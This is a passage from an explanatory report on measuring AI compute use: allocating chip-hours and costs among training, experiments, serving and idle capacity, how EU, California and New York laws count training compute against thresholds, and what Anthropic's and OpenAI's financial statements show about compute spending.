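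Some chips also run two jobs at once. *Valve* (2026) presents a production system that runs offline inference on GPUs that live services leave partly idle. If the company logs a full hour for each job, the total will exceed the number of hours it paid for. Valve's scheduler measures the fraction of a GPU's time slices that are free for offline work, and the company can use the same kind of measurement to divide the hour. If a live service takes 70% of the time slices and a synthetic data job takes 30%, the company logs 0.7 hours for the service and 0.3 for the synthetic data job.

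The account charges the synthetic data job for using the chip, even though the job arguably cost nothing extra because the company would have kept the chip for its customers anyway. That is a good reason to run the job, but if the account charged such jobs nothing, a company could generate a great deal of training data without any of it appearing in the split.

Job logs can also miss hours, because they have no entry for a chip that isn't assigned to a job. The company needs a separate list of all its chips to know how many hours are missing. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses power measurements with a similar gap, from a research cluster of 224 machines with two GPUs each. The measurements cover only GPUs assigned to a job, so the researchers added an assumed 40 watts for every other GPU. When the cluster was empty, this added about 18 kilowatts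 that were missing from the records.

### Sorting jobs after they finish

If the tags are good, most of the sorting is automatic. The main work is to correct tags that later events have made wrong, for example when engineers continue a trial run and release the result.

The scheduler's status labels are a poor guide to what a job was for. On the SAKURAONE cluster, jobs that users cancelled used 73.5% of the GPU time. Konishi and colleagues explain that engineers often set a training run to last longer than they expect to need, watch its progress and stop it when the model no longer improves. Many cancelled jobs were therefore successful training runs. Jobs marked as failed made up 16.9% of all jobs but used only 0.3% of the GPU time, probably because most crashed early.

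A job's size is a better clue to its purpose, but it isn't conclusive. On the same cluster, the largest jobs were mainly continued pretraining, mid-sized ones included fine-tuning, and jobs on one or two machines included evaluation and data preparation. If a month-long job on thousands of chips is tagged as evaluation, the company should check the tag.

### Utilization and the price of an hour

The simplest way to price a job is to multiply the chip-hours it occupied by an hourly price. A company that charges for the operations a job performed, or only for the time its chips were active, will undercharge jobs that use chips poorly.

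Suppose two jobs each use 100 chips for an hour. One reaches 40% of the chips' top speed and the other 10%. The company paid the same amount for each, but if it divides the bill by FLOP, it assigns 80% of the cost to the first job and 20% to the second. Dividing by FLOP would therefore shift cost from generating text to training on it, since generation has lower utilization.

Charging for active time has a similar effect. On the SAKURAONE cluster, median utilization was 98.4% for jobs on 17 to 32 machines, but 23.4% for jobs on one machine and 17.7% on two. Utilization here evidently means the share of time a chip was active, since benchmark training runs on the same cluster reached only 36% to 41% of top speed. If the project had paid only for active time, many evaluation and data preparation jobs would have appeared to cost about a fifth of what they did.

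*Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025) measures three ways Google's own AI chips lose time. The first measure is the share of the fleet's chip-time during which jobs have all the chips they need. The second is the share of that time spent on progress that the job saves, which excludes work lost between the last checkpoint and a failure. The third is the speed of the work as a percentage of the ideal speed for that model. Google's first measure is above 95% for jobs of every size. If it is 95% and we assume 80% and 40% for the others, 100 chip-hours of capacity contain 95 chip-hours with all the necessary chips, 76 of saved progress and the equivalent of about 30 at ideal speed.

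An engineer who wants to improve the system needs all three numbers. The account should charge the job for every hour it held a chip, including time when it held some of its chips and was waiting for the rest, which Google's first measure leaves out.

### Average prices and expensive hours

The hourly price can vary a lot. Companies often buy most of their capacity years ahead and rent the rest at short notice at a higher price. They then have to decide which jobs used the more expensive hours.

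Suppose a company uses 100 chip-hours, of which 80 cost $1 each and 20 cost $2 each, for a total of $120. Research and serving each use half of the hours.

| Who pays for the expensive hours | Research | Serving | Research's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving | $50 | $70 | 42% |
| Both, at the average price | $60 | $60 | 50% |
| Research | $70 | $50 | 58% |

Research's share of the bill varies by about 17 percentage points across the three cases, although every job ran on the same chips for the same time in each. The gap equals the extra cost of the expensive hours ($20) divided by the total bill ($120), as long as each use is large enough to have taken all of those hours.

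Anthropic faced this question on a large scale in the third quarter of 2026. Its $5.0 billion of short-term compute cost "significantly more than comparable compute" under multi-year contracts, according to its amended prospectus, quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Total operating expenses were $17.5 billion, including $2 billion for a donation program, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Compute spending was therefore at most $15.5 billion, and short-term contracts made up at least 32% of it. If short-term compute cost twice as much as long-term compute, $2.5 billion of the $5.0 billion was extra cost, and research's share of compute spending would be at least 16 points higher if that extra cost were assigned to research rather than to serving.

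Short-notice rental could reasonably be charged to either inference or research. A company usually rents at short notice because customers' demand has exceeded its forecast, and without those customers its long-term contracts would have covered its research. But it could have met the demand by taking chips from research. Anthropic's policy of keeping a minimum of compute for model development is therefore as much a cause of the extra rental as the demand is.

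Since neither use alone caused the shortage, the main account should use average prices, with the two extremes in a note. Averaging makes less sense when the price depends on what the job needs. Chips with fast connections cost more, and a large training run that requires them should be charged the higher price. Cloud providers also sell cheaper capacity that they can take back at any time. The FinOps Foundation explains that training can use this capacity because a run can resume from a checkpoint after an interruption. The discount should be credited to the training run that tolerates interruptions, since a service for customers often couldn't have used those chips.

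A company can't simply copy prices from its invoices, because a cloud provider may apply the discount for a long-term commitment to a different account from the one that used the capacity. The sign is that two teams have different hourly prices for the same kind of chip under the same contract.

A company gets no hourly invoice for chips it owns, so it has to spread the purchase price over each chip's expected life. A $35,000 chip costs $0.80 an hour if the company keeps it for five years and $1.33 if it keeps it for three, before electricity and other running costs. The company should divide by all the hours in that period. If it divides only by the hours when the chip had a job, the hourly price already includes idle time, and a separate line for idle capacity would count that time twice and make the total higher than the bill.

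### Allocating idle and shared capacity

An idle GPU costs as much as a working one, so the account has to assign its cost to a category. The first difficulty is deciding which chips are idle. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) samples GPUs once a minute and counts a machine as idle if its utilization stays below 5% for 30 minutes. By that definition, thousands of chips count as idle when a training run waits an hour for a repair, although a compute split should charge those hours to the run.

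Reserved chips can also sit idle. *DeepShare* (2026) examines a university cluster of 219 GPUs, divided among 12 groups with fixed monthly quotas. During one week, average GPU utilization was only 19.8% while jobs waited because their groups had reached their quotas. If a company reserves chips for a research team and the team runs nothing on them, the cost should go to that team's category. This also gives the team a reason to release chips it doesn't need.

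Other idle chips have no obvious owner. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) cites a study of Alibaba's clusters in which many GPUs were idle but often unusable, because they were scattered across machines, lacked enough CPUs, or were in the wrong part of the network for the waiting jobs. Google also leaves some machines underused so that urgent jobs can start quickly.

The best approach is to charge idle capacity to a use when the records show the company kept it for that use, such as chips held for customers' busiest hours. The rest can stay on its own line, and anyone who doesn't want that line can spread the remaining capacity over the other uses. The FinOps Foundation describes three ways to divide shared costs: evenly, in fixed proportions, or in regularly updated proportions.

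In the fictional account, idle capacity costs $0.5 billion. Splitting it evenly among the nine other lines adds about $56 million to each. That raises the smallest line, other internal use, from $100 million to $156 million, which is hard to justify. Dividing it in proportion to cost raises every line by about 5%. Fixed proportions are convenient but become outdated. In a company where research agents' compute use doubles in a few months, the agents' share of the idle cost would soon be too small.

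The same methods work for storage, networks and other equipment that many jobs share. The FinOps Foundation warns that the pool of shared costs tends to grow because nobody pays for it directly, and recommends reviewing it on a schedule. If shared costs grow much faster than the rest of the bill, people have probably been labeling costs as shared to avoid sorting them.

### Reconciling with the bill

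The last step compares the account with two outside totals. The chip-hours used by all jobs plus idle chip-hours should equal the capacity the company had, and the priced lines should add up to what it paid. Timing can create a gap even when the records are right, for instance if the company pays in December for compute it uses in January.

Suppose the fictional company's first draft lists 4.3 billion chip-hours of jobs. Its contracts provided 4.65 billion, so an accountant enters the remaining 350 million as idle capacity and prices them at $2 each, assuming that only older chips were idle. The hours now add up, but the total cost comes to $9.95 billion, $50 million less than the bill.

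The accountant then compares the hours for each kind of chip. The company paid for 1.4 billion hours on newer chips, but the log contains only 1.3 billion because one research cluster had stopped sending its records. The missing 100 million hours were experiments on chips that cost $2.50 an hour, so the draft had recorded $250 million of research as $200 million of idle capacity. The correction raises model development's share from 54% to 56%.

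The hours in the draft added up only because the accountant had calculated idle time as whatever was left over, so the hours of any missing job would be counted as idle. The company should also measure idle time directly, for example by sampling which chips have no job, and check that the result matches the leftover hours.

Reconciliation finds missing hours, double counting and wrong prices, but not wrong tags. If someone tags an experiment as serving and both run on the same kind of chip, the totals remain correct, so finding the error requires examining the job itself.

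### The $10 billion account

The company's corrected account follows. Final runs and experiments use the newer chips, except for their rollouts. Rollouts and everything else run on older chips.

| Use | Cost, billions | Chip-hours, millions |
|---|---|---|
| Updates in final training runs | $0.9 | 360 |
| Rollouts for those runs | $0.6 | 300 |
| Synthetic data | $0.7 | 350 |
| Research experiments | $2.6 | 1,040 |
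| Evaluation | $0.3 | 150 |
| Researchers' AI agents | $0.5 | 250 |
| Other internal use | $0.1 | 50 |
| Paying users | $3.2 | 1,600 |
| Free users | $0.6 | 300 |
| Idle capacity | $0.5 | 250 |
| Total | $10.0 | 4,650 |

The first line covers all of pretraining and the part of post-training that updates the model. The table lists rollouts separately to show the effect of sorting by operation, but they belong to the final runs.

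The company's self-improvement share depends on which of these lines count.

| Definition | Cost that counts, billions | Share of cost | Share of chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs only | $1.5 | 15% | 14% |
| Final runs, experiments and evaluation | $4.4 | 44% | 40% |
| The same, plus synthetic data and research agents | $5.6 | 56% | 53% |
| The same, with idle capacity spread over all uses | $5.9 | 59% | 56% |

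**Final runs only.** This definition counts updates ($0.9 billion) and rollouts ($0.6 billion), which together make up 15% of the bill, or 9% without the rollouts. It resembles the definition behind DeepSeek-V3's published cost. It is a poor measure of self-improvement because it can move in the wrong direction. If the company doubled its spending on experiments and changed nothing else, the share would fall from 15% to 12%.

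**Adding experiments and evaluation.** Experiments and evaluation cost another $2.9 billion and bring the share to 44%. Nearly all of the increase comes from experiments, so errors in that line matter most. If a tenth of the spending counted as experiments belonged elsewhere, the share would be 2.6 points too high. Including evaluation is more debatable, since a safety test may lead to no change in the model. But developers also use evaluations to decide what to fix. Leaving evaluation out lowers the share only to 41%.

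Including synthetic data and research agents adds $1.2 billion and raises the share to 56%. Both uses are inference, but their purpose is to develop models. The share excludes the $0.1 billion of other internal use because it has a different purpose.

**Spreading idle capacity.** The total includes $0.5 billion of idle capacity that isn't assigned to any use. Dividing it in proportion to assigned capacity gives model development 5.6 ÷ 9.5 of it, or about $0.3 billion, and raises model development's share of the total from 56% to 59%, which is also $5.6 billion divided by the $9.5 billion of assigned capacity. If the records showed that the company kept all the idle chips for customers' busiest hours, the share would stay at 56%, and if it kept them all for research, the share would be 61%.

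The third definition is best for a single year, because it includes all the work of developing models and requires no assumption about idle chips. The fourth is better for comparing years. Suppose idle capacity doubles to $1 billion next year and every other line stays the same. The share would fall from 56% to 53% under the third definition, even though the company had not cut its research, but would remain 59% under the fourth.

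Experiments and final updates account for a smaller share of chip-hours than of cost because they use the more expensive chips. The difference is small here, but it would be larger if the two kinds of chip differed more in price.

### What to report

A published split needs enough detail for readers to recalculate it with a different definition. The fictional company could provide that detail in one page, with the account above and the following notes.

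| Item | The company's entry |
|---|---|
| Period and machines | One calendar year, all chips the company owns or rents, but not partners' chips that run its models |
| Totals | $10.0 billion and 4,650 million chip-hours |
| What counts as model development | Final runs, synthetic data, experiments, evaluation and research agents |
| Prices | Average price for each kind of chip, including $0.6 billion of extra cost for short-term contracts |
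| Idle capacity | $0.5 billion, on its own line |
| Mixed jobs | $0.2 billion for customers' requests that later became training data, already included under paying users |
| Coverage | Share of chip-hours with a tag from submission, and any remaining difference from the bill |
| Model development's share | 56% of cost and 53% of chip-hours |
| Range | 53% to 65% of cost |

Mixed jobs need their own line so that readers can reclassify them without double counting. Here, moving the $0.2 billion of mixed jobs from serving to model development would raise model development's share from 56% to 58%.

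The range comes from choices that reasonable people could make differently. The $0.6 billion of extra cost for short-term contracts is spread over every line, so model development is currently assigned 56% of it, about $0.34 billion. If model development were assigned none of it, its overall share would fall to 53%, the bottom of the range. If it were assigned all of it, along with all the idle capacity and the mixed jobs, its share would rise to 65%. Few people would defend all three of those choices together, so 65% is an upper limit rather than a likely value.

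The range is also too wide to use as a margin of error for changes over time. If the share rose from 56% to 60% next year, the increase could be real even though both figures lie within the range. Most of the uncertainty comes from rules that affect both years similarly, so a company that keeps its rules fixed can detect changes much smaller than the range.

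## What AI laws count as training compute

The fictional company's account covers everything its chips did in a year. AI laws count one model's training compute, however long the model took to develop, and only to determine whether it exceeds a set number of operations. If it does, the developer has extra duties. In the EU, for example, the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

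Legislators use compute as the trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model's capabilities. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study written for the Commission, adds that outsiders can check the figure and that it rises with cost, so the duties fall on the developers with the most money. But a threshold treats developers equally only if they all count the same jobs, so the law has to specify which jobs count.

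### The EU's thresholds and what counts toward them

The EU's AI Act has two levels of duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally put a model on the first level if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech isn't covered.

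The second level is for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. A developer can contest this, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

The Act gives little detail on what to count. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which reproduces the Act's explanatory text on the threshold, mentions pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of work meant to improve a model before deployment. The guidelines add a list of cases and a general rule to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

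| Use of compute | Does it count toward 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible | Yes, including discarded outputs |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merged into this one | Yes |
| Experiments that helped only by teaching the staff something | No |
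| Failed trials of synthetic data, if the developer discarded the results | No |
| Evaluation and safety testing | No, if purely diagnostic |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores outputs during reinforcement learning | No |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No |
| Later training by the same developer | Yes |
| Later training by another company | Only that company's own duties depend on it |

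Compute used to generate discarded outputs counts as training compute, as it does in a company's own account. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

No rule specifically covers failed training runs. A run that the developer abandoned completely seems to belong with the experiments, since the staff's knowledge is all that remains from it. If engineers resumed from a failed run's checkpoint, the compute up to that checkpoint shaped the released model and should count. The discarded steps after it probably don't count, although a company's own account would assign them to the final run. For Olmo 3, excluding experiments would leave out most of development, which took 82% of the chip-hours on the main cluster.

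The list also omits reinforcement learning rollouts, but they are private outputs that a model learns from, so they should count in full. The same wording appears to cover outputs bought from another company, since it doesn't depend on who ran the teacher model. The buyer would then have to estimate the size of a model it has never seen.

In distillation, the exclusions can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. In the earlier example of a 300-billion-parameter teacher and a 30-billion-parameter student, generating the data and training the student took 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold. Adding the teacher's training would bring the total to 2.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice the threshold.

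Later training counts because the Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of its large pretraining run as work on the same model, even after release. If a company releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then uses another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for post-training, the model crosses the threshold after release. This rule is hard to reconcile with the recital, which refers to work before deployment, but without it a developer could stay under the threshold by releasing a model early and finishing its training afterwards.

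A company that modifies another company's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that limit is about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the legal threshold, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The European Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below the limit, according to its *General FAQ*.

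### Estimating the total

The guidelines describe two methods for estimating compute. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips, their running time in seconds, their top speed and the share of that speed they reach. For example, 10,000 chips that reach 40% of a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second perform 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2 million seconds, or about 23 days.

The architecture-based method estimates training compute from the model's design. For many large language models, the formula is 6 × parameters × training tokens, so training a model with 133 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

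A developer may use either method, or a different one, if it judges the result to be accurate within 30%. It must estimate the total before the large pretraining run starts. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. Otherwise, it must keep tracking the total for as long as it works on the model.

The two methods often give different results. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Hardware figures usually include everything the chips did, while a count based on the model's design leaves out operations such as recomputation. Near the threshold, the choice of method could decide whether a model exceeds it, since one method might give 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the other 1.26 × 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues wanted developers to report both figures and regulators to use the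 geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is about 1.06 × 10²⁵ here. The Commission instead lets developers choose a method but expects them to document it, along with their assumptions and uncertainties.

### Later changes in the EU

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems but did not change the compute threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the Act as of July 27, 2026, still lists the threshold as 10²⁵ FLOP and marks no amendments to the article. On August 2, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties tied to this threshold.

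The threshold has been controversial for some time. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported revising it. Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10²⁶, because the current one also covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

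The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. It made reviewing it a priority for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that in April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ within months.

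### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has a threshold ten times as high, covering general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. California counts operations on whole numbers as well as on decimals, so the operations used to generate AlphaZero's games would clearly have counted.

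New York's RAISE Act originally used a different definition. The version the governor signed in December 2025 covered models that used both 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute. It also covered smaller models distilled from them if the smaller models' own compute cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. The legislature then rewrote the definition to follow California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed both the cost test and the rule on distilled models. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

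| | EU | California | New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Counts, following California |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts under the general rule | Counts by name | Counts, following California |
| Distillation | The teacher's private outputs count, but not its training | Not mentioned in the count | No longer a separate way for a model to be covered |

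New York's original rule addressed a gap in which a company could train one very large model, keep it private and release only a much smaller student model with similar abilities. Under the amended law, the student is a frontier model only if its own training compute exceeds 10²⁶. The large model is still covered because the definition depends on how the developer trained a model, not on whether the developer released it. The company would therefore still be a frontier developer.

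### One model under three laws

A hypothetical model takes 8 × 10²⁴ operations for pretraining, 3 × 10²⁴ for synthetic data generation and 2 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning. A quarter of the reinforcement learning operations generate rollouts.

| What counts | Total operations | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0.80 × 10²⁵ | No |
| All work that updates parameters, without rollouts | 0.95 × 10²⁵ | No |
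| EU guidelines, if the developer keeps the synthetic data private | 1.30 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| EU guidelines, if the synthetic data is publicly accessible | 1.00 × 10²⁵ | No, because the total has to be greater than 10²⁵ |
| California and New York, counting only the listed stages | 1.00 × 10²⁵ | No, and their threshold is 10²⁶ |
| California and New York, if synthetic data also counts | 1.30 × 10²⁵ | Yes, but their threshold is 10²⁶ |

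Only the EU's law applies to this model, and only because of the private synthetic data. Even that is uncertain, because the 30% margin means a developer whose true total is 1.3 × 10²⁵ could report 1.0 × 10²⁵ in good faith. A developer this close to the threshold would be wise to notify the Commission anyway and argue that the model is not among the most advanced. That argument becomes easier as other models improve, because the Commission compares a model with the best ones at the time.

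If every stage were ten times as large, the model would be well above the EU's threshold, but the same difficulty would arise in the two states. Pretraining and reinforcement learning would total exactly 10²⁶ operations, which isn't enough to cross the states' threshold, while synthetic data would raise the total to 1.3 × 10²⁶. California's list doesn't name synthetic data. A regulator could argue that generating it is part of the training run, and a developer could answer that the run began only after the data existed. The EU's wording is much clearer on this point.

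### Whether inference should count

If a law did not count inference, developers could reduce their counted compute by shifting some of it from training to data generation. A developer planning to pretrain a model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could instead use 7 × 10²⁴ to have a teacher model write better data and 5 × 10²⁴ to train on that data. The total would be the same, but the compute used for parameter updates would fall by more than half. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition gives developers a reason to design training methods that technically comply with the definition but defeat its purpose.

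A count of training compute that excludes inference would leave out almost all the compute used in self-play. Erben and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo Zero used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate each move and 10¹¹ FLOP to train on it, so such a count would include less than 0.2% of that compute.

Counting all inference would be worse, because the law would then cover some models only because they were popular. A model with 50 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Once customers had run a little over 70 trillion tokens through it, the total would pass 10²⁵, although the model would be no more capable than at release. The developer couldn't know this total before training, and might never know it if it had published the parameters, because other people would be running the model on their own machines. The AI Act deals with popularity separately, by making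 the number of users one of the criteria the Commission can consider when it designates a model as a systemic risk regardless of its compute.

Erben and colleagues propose two tests for deciding which inference counts as training compute. A job counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Self-play and rollouts pass the second test, because they would lose much of their value for training a different model. Running a teacher model that supplies probabilities for the student to match during training also passes. Using a teacher to write a dataset in advance fails both tests, because the developer could use the dataset to train many models. They compare this to producing an ordinary dataset, which nobody counts as training.

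They apply the tests to Tülu 405B, another model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers collected answers from several models, had another model grade them, and trained Tülu on pairs of better and worse answers. Under the tests, training on the pairs counts as training compute, but most of the compute used to write and grade the answers doesn't, because other developers could reuse the results.

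The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, whether or not the data is reusable, so a developer that moved 7 × 10²⁴ of its 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP into data generation would still report the full 1.2 × 10²⁵. Under the tests proposed by Erben and colleagues, the same developer could report 5 × 10²⁴. The Commission's rule is better at preventing this kind of shift, but it counts the full compute of generating a dataset for each model trained on it. This is acceptable for a threshold but would be double counting in a company's total.

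The exemption for public data leaves a smaller gap. The Commission exempts this data because synthetic text on the internet may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. That makes sense for a developer who downloads the data, but not for the one who generated it and has the records. In the three-stage example, the developer could avoid the EU's threshold just by publishing the synthetic data. That would also give competitors a dataset that cost about $17 million to generate, assuming 10% utilization of chips that can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and cost $2 an hour. Some companies might accept this, especially those that already publish their models.

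Either approach is harder to apply to products whose models are trained on customer use. When Cursor trains Composer on a user's session, the model's answers are private, model-generated training data, so a literal reading of the guidelines would count the compute that produced them, even though Cursor would have answered the user anyway. Exempting such answers would keep ordinary use from counting as training, but it would also encourage developers to collect training data through products instead of generating it themselves, and an outside regulator would have difficulty telling the two apart.

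None of these rules counts the extra inference compute that can let a released model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP match a larger one. In the EU, the rest of Article 51 lets the Commission classify such a model by its capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute.

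## What company financial statements show

Financial statements record what a company spent in a quarter or a year, including on models it never released, whereas AI laws use the number of operations behind a single model. The statements are the most reliable public source of figures on compute spending, because auditors check the annual accounts and investors can sue over false ones. But accounting rules don't require a company to explain what it used its chips for, so how much a reader can learn about the split between training, inference and experimentation depends mainly on how the company groups its expenses.

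### Grouping by function and by nature

A company can group its expenses by function, meaning what they were for, or by nature, meaning what it bought, such as compute or its employees' work. The usual lines in a grouping by function are cost of revenue (the cost of delivering what customers bought), research and development, sales and marketing, and general and administrative.

Suppose the fictional company with the $10 billion compute bill also paid its staff $3 billion and had no other expenses. Its accountants record the cost of serving free users under sales and marketing, because a free product attracts customers, and they record idle capacity under cost of revenue. All figures are in billions of dollars.

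| | Compute | Staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | $3.7 | $0.2 | $3.9 |
| Research and development | $5.6 | $2.0 | $7.6 |
| Sales and marketing | $0.6 | $0.5 | $1.1 |
| General and administrative | $0.1 | $0.3 | $0.4 |
| Total | $10.0 | $3.0 | $13.0 |

The company publishes only the last column if it reports by function, or only the bottom row if it reports by nature. Neither shows the $5.6 billion of compute for model development. A reader who had both could narrow that figure to between $4.6 billion and $7.6 billion, because research and development cost $7.6 billion and at most $3.0 billion of that was staff. The range is equivalent to 46% to 76% of the compute bill, and the true share is 56%.

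Only grouping costs by function separates serving from research, and the company decides which costs belong to each. If its accountants left the $0.5 billion for researchers' AI agents under cost of revenue, because the agents run on the same machines that serve customers, reported research compute would drop to $5.1 billion.

The line also affects the gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after cost of revenue. If the company had $12 billion in revenue, its gross margin is 67.5%. Moving the cost of serving free users into cost of revenue would cut the margin to 62.5% without changing the company's total spending or revenue.

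### Anthropic's compute line

Anthropic reports compute by nature, in a line called compute and infrastructure expense. The figures come from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic filed it on October 26 and can still change it. The expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Sacra's investment research page, *Anthropic*, reports that a November 2 amendment added the third quarter, when the expense was $9.863 billion. Rijo notes that auditors have not checked the interim statements.

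The year-earlier figures in these sources, with some subtraction, give a longer series. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI, gives the 2023 expense, and *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) gives the 2023 revenue.

| Period | Revenue, billions | Compute and infrastructure, billions | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.04 | $0.43 | $0.09 |
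| First half of 2025 | $1.16 | $2.33 | $0.50 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.38 | $2.05 | $0.68 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 | about $3.4 | about $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 | about $5.6 | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 | $9.86 | $1.72 |

The line combines serving with model development, and neither Lorica nor Sacra gives a figure for serving alone. It must also include some idle capacity. According to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026), Anthropic has mostly bought computing services from cloud providers and recorded the expense as capacity became available, whether or not it had work for the chips.

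### Why revenue per dollar of compute isn't a margin

Before the filing, an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* was most interested in the company's audited gross margin. Compute and infrastructure costs were 58% of revenue in the third quarter, which seems to imply a gross margin of 42%.

Unlike a gross margin, that 42% subtracts the compute used for model development, which lowers it, and leaves out some costs of serving customers, which raises it. If only half of the compute served customers, 71% of revenue was left after paying for that half. The omitted costs include support staff, payment fees and perhaps the share that cloud companies keep when they resell Claude. Strauss and O'Reilly report that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that the filing doesn't disclose how much Anthropic pays each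 of them. If they kept a fifth of those sales, their share would be about 8% of total revenue. On these assumptions, Anthropic's gross margin would be about 63% if it counted their share as a cost of revenue, or 71% if it counted it as a selling expense.

These resale agreements also make the ratio hard to compare with other companies'. Sacra explains that Anthropic records the full amount customers pay through cloud partners as revenue and treats the partners' share as an expense, while OpenAI records only the part it keeps. Suppose a customer pays $100 through a cloud partner, the partner keeps $20, and the compute to serve the customer costs $40. Anthropic's method gives $2.50 of revenue per dollar of compute, while OpenAI's gives $2.00 for the same sale.

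The ratio is a poor guide to changes over time as well. Between the second and third quarters, it fell from 2.08 to 1.72. Assume that half of the second quarter's compute served customers. The fall then has at least two possible explanations:

- The cost of serving stayed the same for each dollar of revenue, and Anthropic doubled its spending on model development, from $2.8 billion to $5.8 billion.
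- Half of the compute still served customers, and the cost of serving rose by 21% for each dollar of revenue.

In the first case, an overseer would see a company putting far more into its next models, with development's share of compute rising from 50% to 59%. In the second, the share wouldn't change. The expensive short-term compute that Anthropic rented that quarter fits either explanation. Price cuts also affected the ratio. Anthropic estimated that they lowered revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, according to Sacra. Without them, and with the same usage, the ratio would have been 1.78.

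A change in how Anthropic pays for chips will soon complicate the line further. Strauss and O'Reilly report that the company increasingly leases equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom, and that accounting rules treat these leases more like investments in equipment. Suppose a company pays $25 million a year for five years to use equipment worth $100 million. Under a service contract, its compute expense is $25 million a year. If it has to account for the deal as though it had bought the equipment with a loan, it records $20 million a year of depreciation. The remaining $25 million over the five years is interest, which companies normally report separately from operating expenses. Its reported compute expense is then a fifth lower, and its revenue per dollar of compute expense is a quarter higher, although it makes the same payments for the same chips.

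The amendment also puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion of this is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, compared with an annualized third-quarter expense of about $39 billion. The commitments show how much capacity the company expects to have, but it can decide how to divide the chips among training, inference and experimentation when they arrive.

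### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI's accounts group expenses by function. *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the blogger Ed Zitron published figures from them in June 2026 and that the Financial Times verified the documents. The accounts are audited, but OpenAI has not filed them with a regulator, so Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* treats them as "reported, not filed".

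Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* lists each line item for 2024 and 2025, and how much of each 2025 item went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. Revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025. The figures below are in billions of dollars.

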